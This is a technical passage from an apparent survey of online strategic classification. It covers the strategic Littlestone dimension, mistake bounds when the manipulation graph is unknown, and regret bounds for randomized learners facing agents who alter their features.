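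### The exact number of unavoidable mistakes

The number of options Δ can greatly overstate the difficulty of learning. Suppose everybody can imitate everybody else. Any rule accepts either everyone or no one, so if some rule is perfect, all the labels are the same. A learner that accepts everyone until its first mistake, and rejects everyone afterwards, makes at most one mistake however many vertices there are. Manipulation makes learning easier here, because without it an adversary could force n mistakes if the candidates are all possible labellings of n vertices.

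*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) finds the exact optimal number of mistakes for every list of rules, finite or infinite, and every graph. Its measure extends the Littlestone dimension, which gives the optimal number when nobody manipulates. The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which each node is an input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and every path from top to bottom agrees with some candidate rule. An adversary can walk down this tree, always taking the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction.

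In the strategic version, a node is a person's possible true position x, and the branches are the mistakes that the learner might observe:

- One branch stands for a positive person whom the learner rejects at x.
- For each vertex v that the person can present, including x, another branch stands for a negative person whom the learner accepts at v.

Every path must again agree with some candidate rule. For a negative person seen at v, the rule only needs to reject a person starting from at least one position from which v is reachable, because the learner never sees the person's true position. The strategic Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

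No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes, because the adversary can simulate the learner in advance, follow the branch for each mistake to the bottom of the tree, and then choose true positions that make one candidate correct in every round.

A learner can also keep its mistakes to this number. It keeps all the rules that agree with its past mistakes, and accepts a vertex v exactly when wrongly accepting a negative person there would lower the dimension of the remaining rules. Wrong acceptances therefore always lower the dimension. Suppose the learner wrongly rejects a positive person at v and the dimension stays at D. The learner has rejected every vertex within that person's reach, so a wrong acceptance at any of them would also have left the dimension at D. All the branches below v would then lead to trees of depth D, which together make a tree of depth D + 1. This contradicts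 the dimension being D, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1.

The dimension is Δ − 1 on the star and 1 on the complete graph. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) separates the two sources of difficulty in a less exact bound, of order k·log k times the ordinary Littlestone dimension, where k is the largest number of possible changes available to any one person.

Margin bounds and this dimension are useful for different problems. The dimension is exact for each particular problem, whereas R²/γ² is exact only in the worst case and in high dimension. But the optimal learner must compute the dimension of many sublists of rules, while the strategic perceptron needs only a dot product and an addition. Bounds that contain Δ give no limit on mistakes for Euclidean moves, because everyone has infinitely many options.

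### When the learner doesn't know the graph

A learner can still use the weighted vote if it has only a larger graph that contains every real option and perhaps some false ones. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang prove the same bound for a slightly modified version of the vote, with the larger graph's Δ in place of the true graph's Δ.

Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang let the learner start with a family of M possible graphs, one of which is right. Their learner runs many copies of the optimal algorithm, each with its own guess about the graph, the rounds in which mistakes occur and the positions from which people came, and then combines the copies by a weighted vote. If some rule is perfect, the number of mistakes is at most of order

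Δ·(D·log T + log M),

up to a further logarithmic factor, where Δ now counts the options in all the graphs together and D is the largest strategic Littlestone dimension under any of them. If the graph can change from round to round, the number of rounds in which the best single graph is wrong about the arriving person's options enters the bound too, again multiplied by Δ. The bound is close to the best possible for some families, since there are problems with about n rules and n graphs in which every deterministic learner can be forced to make on the order of n mistakes.

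### Regret against strategic agents

When no rule is perfect, we can also judge a learner by its regret relative to the best fixed rule. With strategic agents, Stackelberg regret scores the fixed rule on the features people would have shown in response to it. External regret scores it on the features they actually showed, which can be badly misleading. Suppose people can move by up to 0.5, the learner accepts values of at least 1, and a negative person at 0.8 moves to 1. The rule "accept from 1.1" looks correct because it would reject the value 1. But if the learner had published that rule, the person would have moved to 1.1 and been wrongly accepted.

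Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that in some cases, keeping either kind of regret small over time may force the other to grow in proportion to T. They also give a learner for linear rules with nearly matching upper and lower bounds on Stackelberg regret, assuming only that nobody moves farther than a known distance δ. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* describes how the learner keeps dividing the space of possible rules into smaller regions as people arrive.

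The guarantee depends on how finely the data force the learner to divide that space. A person seen at x′ has true features within δ of x′, and could have presented only points within 2δ of x′. The learner therefore knows how a rule would have treated this person only if the rule's boundary is more than 2δ from x′. When people with opposite labels appear in the same place, the rules worth comparing may be the ones the learner can't assess. The regret bound gets worse as the smallest region shrinks, and Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that it can degrade to order T, which makes it vacuous.

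For manipulation graphs, randomness helps only if people see the result of the draw before they respond. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show that if people know only each vertex's chance of acceptance, an adversary can still force Δ·OPT/2 mistakes on average. If the learner instead publishes the rule it draws before people respond, it can occasionally accept everyone and so see their true features. Against an adversary who reacts to the learner, their best regret bound with only logarithmic dependence on N was of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

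Hutton and colleagues reduced the regret to order √(T·log N), the best possible rate even when nobody manipulates. Their learner also accepts everyone in randomly chosen rounds, but it learns from every rejection too, since rejected people show their true features. The rule that accepts everyone may not be among the N candidates, but the learner needs some such rule from outside the list. A learner restricted to the list can have regret of at least order N once T exceeds N, even if one candidate is perfect.

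If some candidate rule is perfect, randomness helps mainly in short sequences. Hutton and colleagues' simplest learner accepts everyone with probability p and otherwise picks one of the remaining rules at random. If few of those rules would misjudge the next person, a random pick is probably right. If many would, a random pick is likely to err, but accepting everyone would eliminate all the rules that are wrong about that person. With N rules, T people and p = √(ln N/T), the expected number of mistakes is at most 2√(T·ln N). For 1,000 rules and 1,000 people, that bound is about 166, whereas an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 999 mistakes on a star with 1,000 leaves. But once T exceeds N², every learner, random or not, makes on the order of N mistakes on a graph that Hutton and colleagues construct.
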